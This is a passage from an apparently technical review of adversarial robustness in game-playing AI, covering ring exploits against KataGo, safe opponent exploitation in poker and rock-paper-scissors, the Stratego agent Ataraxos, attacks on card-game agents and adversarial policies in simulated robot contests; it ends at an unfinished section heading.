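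They also trained a convolutional network by the same self-play method for comparison. The adversary trained against the transformer beat this network too, so the weakness it exploited is not specific to transformers. Both programs became vulnerable early in training and grew more vulnerable as they got stronger. This suggests that much of the problem comes from self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that evaluate rings as it does.

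Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got better results by combining convolutional and transformer layers in a network called ResTNet. The original cyclic adversary played 30 games from each of 24 openings, taken from games in which it had got KataGo to form a ring. It won 70% of them against a purely convolutional network of the same depth and 24% against ResTNet. ResTNet also predicted more accurately who would end up owning the stones in the ring, and it played ordinary Go better.

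That is a large improvement, but Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against ResTNet. KataGo's December 2023 network did even better against the original adversary and still lost most of its games to a retrained one. Both networks in the comparison were also fairly small and had learned from human games instead of self-play. ResTNet may well be more robust than an ordinary network, but this experiment can't show how hard it would be for an adversary trained against ResTNet to beat it.

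### How much does extra search help?

Tseng and colleagues judge the value of search by giving a program more of it and comparing how quickly the program improves against an adversary and against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. All the defended programs improved more slowly against the strongest adversaries than against their copies.

The table converts the win rates to Elo points, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games, and shows roughly how much the victim gained each time its visits doubled.

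| Victim | Adversary | Range of visits | Elo gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | Original cyclic | 4,096 to 10 million | 39 |
| December 2023 network | Narrow ring | 4,096 to 65,536 | 70 |
| May 2024 network | Large ring | 4,096 to 65,536 | 37 |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round | 4,096 to 65,536 | 30 |
| Nine rounds | Bamboo-joint | 512 to 4,096 | 268 |
| Nine rounds | Early-passing | 512 to 4,096 | 304 |

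For comparison, KataGo's training site estimates that doubling a network's speed is worth around 150 to 250 points in games between its own networks. The comparison is only approximate, because those games use hundreds of visits per move and extra search tends to help less at larger budgets. Still, extra search helps against the bamboo-joint and early-passing attacks about as much as could be hoped, and helps very little against the large-ring and ninth-round attacks. More than a year of training on rings made the May 2024 network harder to beat at a given search budget, but it gained no more from each doubling of search than the original KataGo had.

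If each doubling of visits adds 37 points, the May network would need about 400 billion visits per move to limit the large-ring adversary to winning 1% of games. Each move would take over four years on good home hardware. This estimate extrapolates a long way from two measurements, but it shows how far search alone is from solving the problem. The adversary had trained only against victims using 1,024 visits or fewer.

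The number of moves between the mistake and the loss explains part of the difference. In the gift attack, this number is small and fixed, so a moderate search is enough to detect the danger. In ring attacks, it can be larger, as it was in the original ring attack.

Pelrine, the team's Go expert, found the same difference when he copied the new attacks. He made the gift attack work when KataGo used a single visit, but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. The narrow-ring attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. With the large-ring attack, he beat the December 2023 network on his third attempt, even though it used 4,096 visits. He found the transformer the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits.

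### Why a defence misses the next ring

The ring attacks that defeated each defence look much alike to a human. Over the nine rounds, they differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. Some adversaries put a large group there, others put a small one, and the last used a compact diamond of four stones. The right response hardly changes. The player with the ring should capture the group inside before the opponent captures the ring, and Tseng and colleagues say an amateur can do this virtually every time.

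KataGo learned to handle the rings it met in training without learning this general response. Adding more ring games to training doesn't seem to be enough, since the nine-round version played far more of them than Wu's networks did. The two defences also left some of the same gaps. The ninth-round adversary won 36% of games against Wu's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, although it had never faced that network before.

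In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that adding positions by hand has corrected the vast majority of the rings that KataGo used to misjudge, but that there are too many possible cases to cover this way. A fight between surrounded groups depends on how many liberties each group has, which liberties they share, how large their eyes are, and whether the fight involves two, three or four groups. As a made-up example, six such features with four possible values each would give 4,096 kinds of fight.

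Ordinary fights vary just as much, but they come up constantly in self-play, so the network gets enough practice to judge most of them. Rings are rare, and Wu thinks the network relies on shortcuts that work for ordinary groups. One such shortcut concerns eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. If the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to an eye, the eye is usually false and won't protect the group. In some rings, though, the stones around the eye connect around the ring, so an eye that looks false is real. People also get this wrong at first, but usually understand it after a few examples.

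Wu largely agrees with Tseng and colleagues about what has gone wrong, but he is more doubtful that enough examples would eventually fix it. Tseng and colleagues think they might, because each known attack is easy to defend against and most of the effort goes into finding new ones. They propose faster ways of generating attacks and training methods that aim for equilibrium strategies. Wu expects that training will always miss some configuration, and describes the problem as "still unsolved" from a research point of view.

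The results so far fit both views. The original adversary still won most of its games against the undefended KataGo at 10 million visits, while no new adversary won more than 56% of its games against a defended KataGo at 65,536 visits. The attacks have become less reliable, but each new one except the gift attack has come from the same broad family as the one before.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo itself has since moved to transformers. According to its training site, the first official release to support them came out on July 29, 2026, and the main training run began switching to them in late August. The strongest network with a reliable rating is now kata1-tf3-b11c768-s12382M-d6533M. According to the site, the transformers are stronger and more efficient than all the earlier models, and should improve further once the developers fix some problems in training.

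Those ratings come from games between KataGo's own networks, so they don't measure how well a network would resist an adversary trained to beat it. Tseng and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that switching to a transformer would remove the weakness. But their transformer was small and had little training, so the new networks could be more robust. Testing that would require training a new adversary against one of them.

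In July 2026, shortly before the switch, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in an official match. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he played with a two-stone handicap and a time advantage because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on equal terms. The handicap was worth about 17 points, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not search during Shin's turns.

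*'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

Shin does not seem to have used the ring exploit. In the second game, he played a long corner sequence called the Flying Dagger, which fills much of the board early and leaves less room for a stronger opponent to catch up. He then kept his lead through a difficult middle game and to the end. Early versions of KataGo had trouble with the Flying Dagger, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost a game to a professional who played it. But KataGo's developers had long since added positions from that sequence to its training, and Shin's lead shrank during the game.

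The winning margins were also far smaller than the swing from capturing a large ring, which can be a hundred points or more. KataGo started about 17 points behind and made up roughly 12 points in the second game and 5 or 6 in the third. Shin won because he kept enough of his handicap, so the match is evidence about ordinary playing strength over three games and doesn't show whether KataGo still misjudges rings.

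Shin's cautious approach is also a poor way to discover such a weakness. According to the Chinese report, when a program leaves one of its groups in danger, a human opponent almost always assumes that it has an answer ready, so strong players avoid fights. But the ring exploit depends on attacking a group that KataGo has left in danger by mistake.

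## Should a planner adapt to its opponent or play a fixed safe strategy?

A fixed strategy that is close to an equilibrium is the better choice against a strong or unknown opponent. Adapting wins more against weak opponents, but the planner has to limit what it can lose if it misjudges them. It can calculate that limit exactly in small games, but not in games as large as Go or Stratego.

A fixed strategy isn't necessarily safe. KataGo stayed the same throughout the attacks on it, so the adversary could set the same trap in every game.

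### The opponent inside the search

Most game search assumes the opponent plays like the planner. This makes the planner too cautious against weaker players, because it avoids setting traps they would often fall for.

Assuming that the opponent plays like the planner can also hide danger, because the simulated opponent then has the planner's blind spots. This is probably why KataGo's search missed threats to its ring-shaped groups of stones.

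A planner can avoid both problems by simulating the opponent it actually faces, as KataGo's adversary did. But that adversary's target, KataGo, never changed. If an opponent can change tactics, an accurate model of it may become wrong at any moment.

### What it costs to exploit a habit

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time. This gives an expected result of 0 against any opponent.

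Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper then gains an average of $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$ a round. But if the opponent switches to always playing scissors, paper loses 1 a round, so each round after the switch cancels four rounds of gains. Playing paper is worthwhile only if the planner is more than 80% sure that the opponent will keep its habit for another round.

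The planner can reduce the risk by playing paper in a share $w$ of rounds and choosing evenly among the three moves in the rest. It then gains an average of $0.25w$ a round if the opponent keeps favouring rock, and loses an average of at most $w$ if the opponent adapts. This mix is inefficient because the even part still includes scissors, which does badly against rock. If the planner instead keeps rock at one third and moves a probability $\varepsilon$ from scissors to paper, it gains $0.5\varepsilon$ and loses at most $\varepsilon$, which is twice the gain for the same risk. The table compares simple mixing with the best strategy at each level of risk.

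| Largest possible loss per round | Gain from simple mixing | Gain from the best strategy | Best strategy (rock, paper, scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 33%, 43%, 23% |
| 0.33 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 33%, 67%, 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 25%, 75%, 0% |
| 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0%, 100%, 0% |

With the right strategy, a third of the risk is enough for two thirds of the gain.

### Safe search with hidden information

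The fixed strategy in this game has to be random, but ordinary search can end up choosing the same move every time. Suppose the opponent has already chosen a move in secret, and the planner's search assumes that each move is equally likely. Every reply is then worth 0 on average, so the search may always choose rock, which a real opponent can beat every time with paper.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains that when players have hidden information, the best strategy in one part of the game (a subgame) can depend on the strategy in parts that the players never reached. The planner therefore can't solve the current subgame in isolation, as it could in chess or Go.

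Safe subgame solving starts with a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and improves it during play. The planner calculates what each hand the opponent could hold is worth against the blueprint. It then looks for a better strategy that doesn't raise the value of any of those hands. In the example, each of the opponent's secret choices is worth 0 against a blueprint that plays every move equally often. Always replying with rock would raise the value of paper to 1, so the planner rejects it. If the values are accurate, the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint.

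This takes more computation when the opponent can hide more. A player in Texas hold'em has one of 1,326 possible hands. In the board game Stratego, each player can secretly arrange 40 pieces in over $10^{33}$ ways.

### Ataraxos against a Stratego champion

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues use a simpler search for Stratego in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025, revised 2026). Their agent, Ataraxos, learned by self-play. In games like rock-paper-scissors, self-play can cycle through strategies, with each new one beating the last but losing to an older one. To prevent this, training keeps the agent's choices fairly random at first and makes smaller changes to the strategy as the randomness falls. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the randomness too quickly, the agent often became easy to exploit.

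A separate belief network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from the course of the game. Ataraxos then chooses each move in four steps:

1. It draws possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network.
2. It tries every legal move in those arrangements and simulates 40 moves ahead, with its own policy choosing for both sides. It runs about 1,000 simulations in total.
3. It averages the value network's estimates of the final positions for each candidate move.
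4. It makes the better moves more likely and picks one at random from the resulting probabilities.

The last step uses the formula

$$\pi(a) \propto \Big[\, e^{\,q(a)}\, \rho(a)^{0.002}\, \pi_\theta(a)^{0.02} \,\Big]^{1/0.022}$$

where $q(a)$ is the average value of move $a$, on a scale from −1 to 1, and $\pi_\theta(a)$ is its probability under the trained policy. The policy $\rho$ picks a piece at random and then moves it at random. If $\pi_\theta$ and $\rho$ both rate two moves as equally likely, a lead of 0.01 in value makes one about 1.6 times as likely as the other, and a lead of 0.1 makes it about 94 times as likely.

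The simulated opponent is still Ataraxos itself, and the term $\pi_\theta(a)^{0.02}$ limits how much the search can rely on the opponent playing that way. The agent is rated 2,095 Elo without search and 2,218 with it. When Sokota and colleagues removed the term, the rating fell to 1,733, far below the rating without search. They explain that the search then exploits quirks of the agent's own policy that other opponents don't share.

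Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. He knew it would not adapt to him, so he could reuse any weakness he found. He also earned extra money for each win or draw. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. Vincent de Boer, another multiple world champion, considered the arrangement a large handicap for Ataraxos.

The conditions make this a better test than the one for DeepNash, an earlier Stratego agent that played without search. DeepNash won 42 of 50 online games, but its opponents didn't know they were playing a program, let alone one with a fixed strategy. In a later demonstration at the 2023 world championship, it won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the top-ranked players who faced it beat it.

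Niemeijer also played two 50-game series of Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per player, against another agent built in the same way. Counting draws as half a win, the agent scored 55% without search and 67% with it. He faced the searching version second, and his 50 games against the same policy should have helped him. With so few games, the 12-point difference could still be due to chance.

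### What 20 games can show

Sokota and colleagues report no test against an opponent trained to beat Ataraxos, so its exploitability is unknown. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker's results give only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker might win more. Niemeijer lost the match, so his result doesn't show whether Ataraxos can be exploited.

The match was too short to estimate even Niemeijer's own chances precisely. If the games were independent, one win in 20 would be compatible with a true win rate of up to about 22%. Luck in Stratego also hides a player's weaknesses. If Niemeijer had found a trick after ten games that raised his expected score from 15% to 35%, he would have scored only two more points on average in the remaining ten.

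Twenty games also give a person little chance of discovering an exploit like the one against KataGo's rings.

Experts have also looked for weaknesses in a planner for Diplomacy, a seven-player game of war and negotiation. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), two leading players each played a version without negotiation against six copies of an agent. An equal share of the score would be 14.3%. The humans averaged 22.5% against the agent without search and 5.7% against it with search, over 35 games in each case. This suggests that search removed weaknesses that experts could find, even though the agent has no equilibrium guarantee in this game. *Student of Games* (2021) notes that such guarantees mean less in games with more than two players.

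### Restricted Nash responses

The adaptive approach starts with a model of the opponent and asks how far to trust it. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, answer with a modified game. In each round, the opponent has to follow the model with probability $p$ and can otherwise do whatever hurts the agent most. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a restricted Nash response. It maximises

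$$p\,u(\sigma,\hat\sigma) + (1-p)\min_{\sigma'} u(\sigma,\sigma')$$

where $u$ is the agent's expected result, $\sigma$ its strategy, $\hat\sigma$ the model and $\sigma'$ any strategy the opponent might choose.

Against the opponent who favours rock, the restricted Nash response is to play all three moves equally often when $p$ is below 2/3. When $p$ is between 2/3 and 8/9, the response is to play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, as in the second row of the table above. When $p$ is above 8/9, it is to play paper every time. Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy that is equally or less exploitable can win more against the model.

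They tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em. For each of seven poker programs, they built a model from the program's past hands and computed an approximate best response and a restricted Nash response. They chose $p$ to keep the restricted Nash response's exploitability near 100. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand for four of the programs. The last two columns show averages over all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program.

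| Target program | Near-equilibrium strategy | Best response | Restricted Nash response | Best response, average | Restricted Nash response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −148 | 46 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −129 | 43 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 | −11 | 58 |

The best responses won the most against their targets but lost to most of the other programs. The best response to A60 averaged a loss even with the 2,170 it won from A60 included. The restricted Nash responses won less against their targets but stayed profitable on average. The near-equilibrium strategy averaged 56, so most of the adaptive strategies did no better unless they met the right opponent.

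Johanson and colleagues typically used 5 million hands to build each opponent model, far more than an agent could see during a match. They therefore prepared four counter-strategies in advance and let the agent choose among them based on its results during 1,000-hand matches. Against two unfamiliar programs, an agent choosing among restricted Nash responses won more than the near-equilibrium strategy, while one choosing among best responses did poorly.

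### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted Nash response limits the expected loss in each round, but small losses can add up over a long match. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) sets a stricter standard, which requires the agent's expected payoff over the whole match to be at least what an equilibrium strategy guarantees.

The agent can meet this standard and still depart from equilibrium play only if the opponent can make gifts, which are mistakes that lose something even against an equilibrium strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because playing each move equally often ties on average with any strategy. Trying to exploit the opponent who favours rock therefore always risks ending up behind.

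Now suppose a player who throws too late forfeits the round. If the opponent throws late while the agent is playing evenly, the agent gains 1 that the opponent could have avoided losing. The agent can then risk up to 1 in total, for example by playing paper once or by accepting a risk of 0.1 for ten rounds.

In general, the agent keeps an account $k_t$ that starts at zero. In round $t$ it may use any strategy $\sigma_t$ with an exploitability of at most $k_t$, and then it updates the account:

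$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(\sigma_t, a_t) - v^*$$

Here $a_t$ is the opponent's move and $v^*$ is the value of the game. The account can't fall below zero, because the agent never risks more than the account holds. The update uses the expected result against the opponent's move instead of the actual result, since an agent that risked its lucky winnings could end up behind on average.

*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the standard slightly. Its algorithm can exploit opponents even in games without gifts. In rock-paper-scissors, the algorithm's expected loss over a whole match is at most the difference between winning and losing one round. It starts very close to the equilibrium strategy. Each time another fixed strategy would have done much better, it doubles the weight on a learning algorithm that looks for good responses.

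Under the guarantee, an exploitable opponent will eventually lose a lot, but this can take a very long time. In a million-round match with the published settings, the algorithm would need about 71,000 rounds before each doubling against the opponent who favours rock. It would keep some weight on even play until about round 925,000.

All of these guarantees also need an equilibrium strategy, or at least its value, and nobody has an exact one for large games. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) therefore measures safety against the worst result the agent's approximate strategy already allows. An agent with a weak starting strategy can then exploit opponents without becoming much worse, but it still lacks the safety of an equilibrium strategy.

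### Opponent models in search

A planner can include a model of the opponent in its search tree. Hernandez (2022), in *Opponent Awareness at all levels of the Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Stack*, did this with Monte Carlo tree search during training, and agents needed fewer games to learn responses to particular opponents. The search looks for a best response to the model, so with enough simulations it becomes as brittle as the poker strategies above.

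Some methods for hidden-information games restrict the search to prevent this. A restricted Nash response requires solving the whole game again whenever the opponent model changes, which is impractical in a large game. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* adjusts the strategy only for the current subgame. The adjustment can fall anywhere between safe play and full exploitation, with a proven limit on exploitability.

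The planner also has to learn its model of the opponent from incomplete evidence. In poker, a player who folds doesn't show their cards, so the hands the planner sees are not a fair sample. It may need to make unusual bets to learn how the opponent responds. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies the same worst-case limit to these probing bets as to the rest of the strategy. Errors in the model can then reduce the planner's winnings but can't lower its expected result below the limit.

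Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, judges that opponent modelling has so far had quite limited success in such games.

### Detecting a habit and checking the response

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, combine detection with a direct safety check. Their method, CS-RNR, starts with an equilibrium strategy and works as follows:

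1. **Count.** The agent groups similar situations and records how often the opponent takes each action in each group. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature version of poker, this gives 30 frequencies to watch.
2. **Detect.** It puts a confidence interval around each frequency. It flags a habit only if the whole interval is more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The chance of any false alarm during the match is at most 5%.
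3. **Model.** It assumes the smallest deviation that fits the interval. If the equilibrium frequency of raising is 30% and the interval runs from 48% to 72%, the model raises by 18 points more than the equilibrium.
4. **Respond.** It computes restricted Nash responses to this model for several values of $p$.
5. **Check.** It calculates the exact best response to each candidate strategy. If that opponent could win more than a fixed budget, the agent discards the candidate.

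The agent repeats steps 2 to 5 at six points in an 800-hand match and raises $p$ by at most two levels each time. Because the last step doesn't use the model, a mistaken model can make the agent miss an opportunity but can't make it exceed the budget.

Li and Huang tested CS-RNR against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc. Once its play had settled, it gained 6.2 times as much as a rule that waits for strong evidence and then exploits fully. That rule never started exploiting any of the 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread over many situations. Mixing the equilibrium strategy with a best response to the same opponent model gave an exploitability of 2.04 chips per hand, far above the budget of 0.15. CS-RNR stayed within its budget in all 36,000 hands that Li and Huang checked across three games.

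The budget applies to each hand, so an opponent who knew the agent's strategy could still win up to 120 chips on average over 800 hands. The agent also needs a lot of evidence to confirm a deviation. Even with a simpler interval, valid only at one moment chosen in advance, it would need about 90 observations in one group of situations for a deviation of 30 points, and about 1,400 for one of 15. In a larger version of Leduc, short matches often ended before the agent had confirmed anything.

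Step 5 is the main obstacle to using the method in larger games because it requires an exact best response, which nobody can compute for Go or Stratego. Training an adversary instead would give only a lower bound on what an opponent could win, so a candidate could pass the check and still lose more than the check allows.

### When the opponent switches or pretends

CS-RNR is better at detecting a habit than at detecting that it has ended, because it keeps adding new observations to the old ones. Suppose an opponent raises 60% of the time for 400 observations and then returns to the equilibrium rate of 30%. With the simpler interval, the agent would need about 300 more observations to withdraw the flag. Until then it would keep responding to the old habit, although its budget would still limit the damage.

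Giving more weight to recent moves helps the agent notice a switch sooner, but also makes it more likely to mistake random variation for a switch. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) describes a planner in which a language model reads the history before each move and picks the opponent's likely strategy from a list. The language model is instructed to favour the most recent consistent behaviour after a shift. The planner then simulates its own options against that strategy and plays the best one.

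An opponent can also deliberately teach the agent a false pattern for a few rounds and then exploit its response. *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (2023) credits Sandholm with naming this the "get-taught-and-exploited" problem.

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can fake a rock habit without losing points on average, as long as the agent picks evenly among the three moves. Suppose the agent does this until the evidence favours the rock habit by 20 to 1, which takes about 50 rounds on average. The agent then switches to paper, and the opponent switches to scissors. After three scissors in a row, the evidence is 64 to 1 that the opponent now always plays scissors, and the agent returns to even play, 3 points behind. The opponent can then start again.

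The opponent gains even more from a less obvious switch. If it plays scissors half the time, and rock and paper a quarter of the time each, the agent loses an average of only 0.25 points a round by playing paper. But the agent now needs about 17 rounds to reach evidence of 20 to 1, and loses about 4.3 points in that time.

The agent therefore has to limit its response as well as detect changes faster. If it had played paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, three rounds of scissors would have cost it 1 point on average instead of 3. If it had used Ganzfried and Sandholm's account, it would have lost nothing on average, because the opponent had made no gifts and the agent would have kept playing all three moves equally often. In a game with gifts, the opponent can still set such a trap, but it must first give away at least as much as it can expect to win back.

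Adaptation can also work against the attacker. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) studies a player seeking a winning strategy against a program that keeps learning. The player can test a strategy only by using it, but each use gives the program a chance to learn the right reply, so past wins can overstate the chance of winning the next game. KataGo's adversary did not have this problem because it could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as it needed.

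## Are planners more robust than model-free policies?

Planners have a clear advantage after a rule change if they receive the new rules, because they can use those rules immediately. They also seem somewhat more robust to opponents trained to beat them. But most studies compare agents that differ in other ways besides whether they search, and most tests of rule changes don't include planners.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

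To isolate the effect of planning, a study has to keep five other things the same:

1. The network. The simplest way to do this is to test one agent twice, with search switched on and off.
2. The training data. An agent that has met more varied positions may be more robust for that reason alone.
3. The computation per move. Search can use hundreds of network evaluations where a policy uses one. A study could give the model-free agent a larger network that takes equally long to run, but then the networks differ.
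4. The attacker's budget. Each agent needs its own attacker, with the same amount of training. An attacker trained against one agent usually does worse against another, which can make the second agent look safe.
5. Knowledge of the change. A planner with an updated simulator already knows the new rules. A fair test would let the model-free agent retrain in the same simulator.

Search makes an agent stronger in general, so it loses less often to all opponents. A planner's lower loss rate against an attacker is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the planner and the model-free policy are about equally strong overall.

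The Go experiments come closest to meeting these conditions. Wang and colleagues tested one KataGo network with different amounts of search, but always against the same adversary. Timbers and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each planning budget of an AlphaZero-style agent. In both cases, search helped but did not remove the weakness.

### Searching a card game with hidden hands

*Legends of Code and Magic* is a two-player card game designed for AI research. Each player builds a 30-card deck from a pool of 120 cards and uses it to reduce the opponent's health to zero. The game generates a new pool every time, so agents can't memorise the cards. When the battle starts, the opponent's hidden cards could be in about $2^{101}$ states.

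The winner of the last competition, in 2022, was ByteRL, a model-free policy. Haluška and Schmid (2024), in *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, argue that current search methods are unusable in such games because they have to list every possible hidden state. Dustin Rubin, in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, gets around this by sampling. Rubin's agent chooses each turn in four steps:

1. It builds candidate plans for the whole turn and keeps the most promising ones.
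2. It draws a sample of "worlds", which are hands and decks the opponent might have.
3. It tries every plan in every world, simulates one turn by the opponent in reply, and has the value network score the result.
4. It averages each plan's scores over the worlds and plays the best plan.

This is a form of perfect information Monte Carlo search, which treats each sampled world as a game with all the cards face up. *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010) explains the method's best-known flaw, strategy fusion. The search evaluates moves as if the player could choose a different strategy in each world, but a real player can't tell the worlds apart and has to choose one strategy for all of them.

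Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed 0.8 or guess the colour of a face-down card, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Guessing is worth 0.5 on average. But the search treats the card as visible in each sampled world, so it always picks the right colour, values guessing at 1 and turns down the 0.8. Sampling more worlds doesn't help, because the same error occurs in all of them.

A related flaw, non-locality, is that the search ignores what the opponent's earlier choices reveal. If an opponent holding a winning card would already have played it, they probably don't hold it, but the search may keep sampling worlds in which they do.

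These flaws do little harm in some games. Long and colleagues compared this kind of search with near-perfect play in the last three tricks of Skat, a three-player card game. About 15% of deals were still undecided at that point, and the search lost an average of 0.42 tournament points on each of them. That adds up to about 11 points over a 180-deal tournament, while luck typically moves a player's total by several hundred.

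In small artificial games, the search did worst when the last few moves often decided the winner. It did better when play quickly revealed the hidden information, as in games where players lay their cards face up on the table. Rubin measured these properties in *Legends of Code and Magic* and found that they favoured the search.

Rubin's agent is also less prone to strategy fusion than the standard method, because it tests the same plan in every world and its value network is given only the agent's own cards. A search that planned several of its own turns ahead in each world would be more prone to it. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024), in *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, propose another remedy: delaying the point at which the search assumes perfect information.

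### Attacking the card-playing agents

An agent that plays well on average despite a flawed search might still be easy to exploit. To test this, Rubin repeated an attack that Haluška and Schmid had used on ByteRL, in which a model-free policy trains against one frozen opponent. Rubin trained three attackers for 250 rounds each, one against ByteRL and one against each of two search agents.

| Agent under attack | Attacker's wins, average of last five tests | Attacker's best test |
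|---|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Search with 16 worlds | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| Search with 64 worlds | 69.3% | 74.5% |

Both players use the same deck and take turns going first, so an equilibrium strategy would hold any attacker to about 50%. The attacks therefore show that ByteRL is exploitable by at least 40 percentage points, compared with at least 12 and 19 for the search agents. A difference in general strength doesn't explain the gap, because versions of the search agent that weren't told the opponent's deck scored only 50.5% to 56.6% against ByteRL.

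The comparison is less fair in other ways. ByteRL's network has a memory of earlier moves and was trained through large-scale self-play, while Rubin's networks have no memory and were trained to imitate other agents' games. The search agents also knew which cards were in the opponent's deck. In games against ByteRL, that knowledge raised the search agent's score from 50.5% to 59.6%.

The most useful missing test is an attack on Rubin's network without search. Against ByteRL, that network won 26.8% of games without search and 51.35% with it. Search clearly makes the agent stronger, but without the missing test it isn't clear how much of its resistance to attack comes from search rather than the network.

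Surprisingly, the agent that sampled more worlds was easier to exploit. This may be because a small sample makes the agent's choices noisier and so harder for an attacker to predict. But each result comes from a single training run, so the difference could also be due to chance. According to one caption, both search agents used 64 worlds. If that is right, the two attacks were the same test run twice, and the seven-point gap is only a measure of how much the results vary. The competition version of the agent sampled up to 384 worlds, and Rubin expects it to be more exploitable than these figures suggest.

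The attackers also practised on only 32 card pools. Haluška and Schmid ran their attack five times at each of several pool counts, and it won 90.4% of games with 32 pools, 80.1% with 256 and 54.2% with 1,024. The attack seems to depend heavily on practising with a small set of cards, but the real game creates a new pool every time. ByteRL may therefore be much harder to exploit in the full game than with 32 pools, and the gap between it and the search agents could be smaller.

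Still, the attacker did better against ByteRL than against the search agents at every stage of training, and by more than 20 points at the end, so the search agents probably resist this particular attack better.

### A model-free agent that stayed first for two months

Some model-free agents also hold up well against people who have plenty of time to look for weaknesses. *Generals.io* is an online strategy game in which players spread armies over a grid and try to capture the opponent's base, seeing only their own cells and the cells next to them. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play it in seven days on four graphics processors. The agent doesn't search, and on a laptop it chooses a move in about 32 milliseconds. The game allows half a second per move.

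A fixed version of the agent played on the public two-player ladder for two months, from April to June 2026. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%) and came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped with that period.

By late September, it had played the two highest-rated humans, winning 189 of 256 games against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, and 32 of 50 against shimatetsu. This is a much longer test than the 20 games a Stratego champion played against the planner Ataraxos. The site also publishes every game, so players could study how the agent plays. The agent won 12 of the 15 games these two played against it after the two months ended, which gives no sign that either had found a reliable exploit.

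But Straka and colleagues report no tests against an opponent trained to beat the agent, and none with changed rules. They also had no comparable planner to test it against. The closest was Human.exe, a handwritten program that calculates routes and interceptions, and the agent beat it in all 13 of their rated games. Because Human.exe is a much weaker player and is built completely differently, those wins don't show whether search would help or hurt in this game.

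### Trained attackers against policies without search

A good record against ordinary opponents is weak evidence that an agent can withstand a trained attacker. The research on adversarial policies that led to the KataGo attack began with model-free victims. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked policies that control simulated robots in simple contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty shootouts. The victims had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Each adversary trained for only 20 million and could observe the victim's actions but not the inside of its network.

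In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normally trained blocker won 47% of the time. The adversary, playing as the blocker, won 86% of the time, though it never stood up and only fell to the ground in a contorted position.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. Against a normal blocker, the runner then lost 78% of the time instead of 47%. Against the adversary, however, it won 99% of the time. The adversary had therefore been winning almost entirely by affecting what the runner observed, rather than by getting in its way.

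Blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of the time, so being unfamiliar wasn't enough to beat the runner. The adversary had to find particular positions that disrupted the runner's policy.

Further training protected the runner against that adversary, but when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, they found a new adversary that beat the retrained runner, this time by physically interfering with it. Tseng and colleagues later found the same problem with KataGo.

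Gleave and colleagues did not test a planner. A planner with an accurate physics simulator might discover that an opponent on the ground can't stop it, if it simulates far enough ahead. If its simulations stop too early, it relies on a value network, which could misjudge these strange positions just as KataGo's misjudged ring-shaped groups of stones.

### Making Atari games easier

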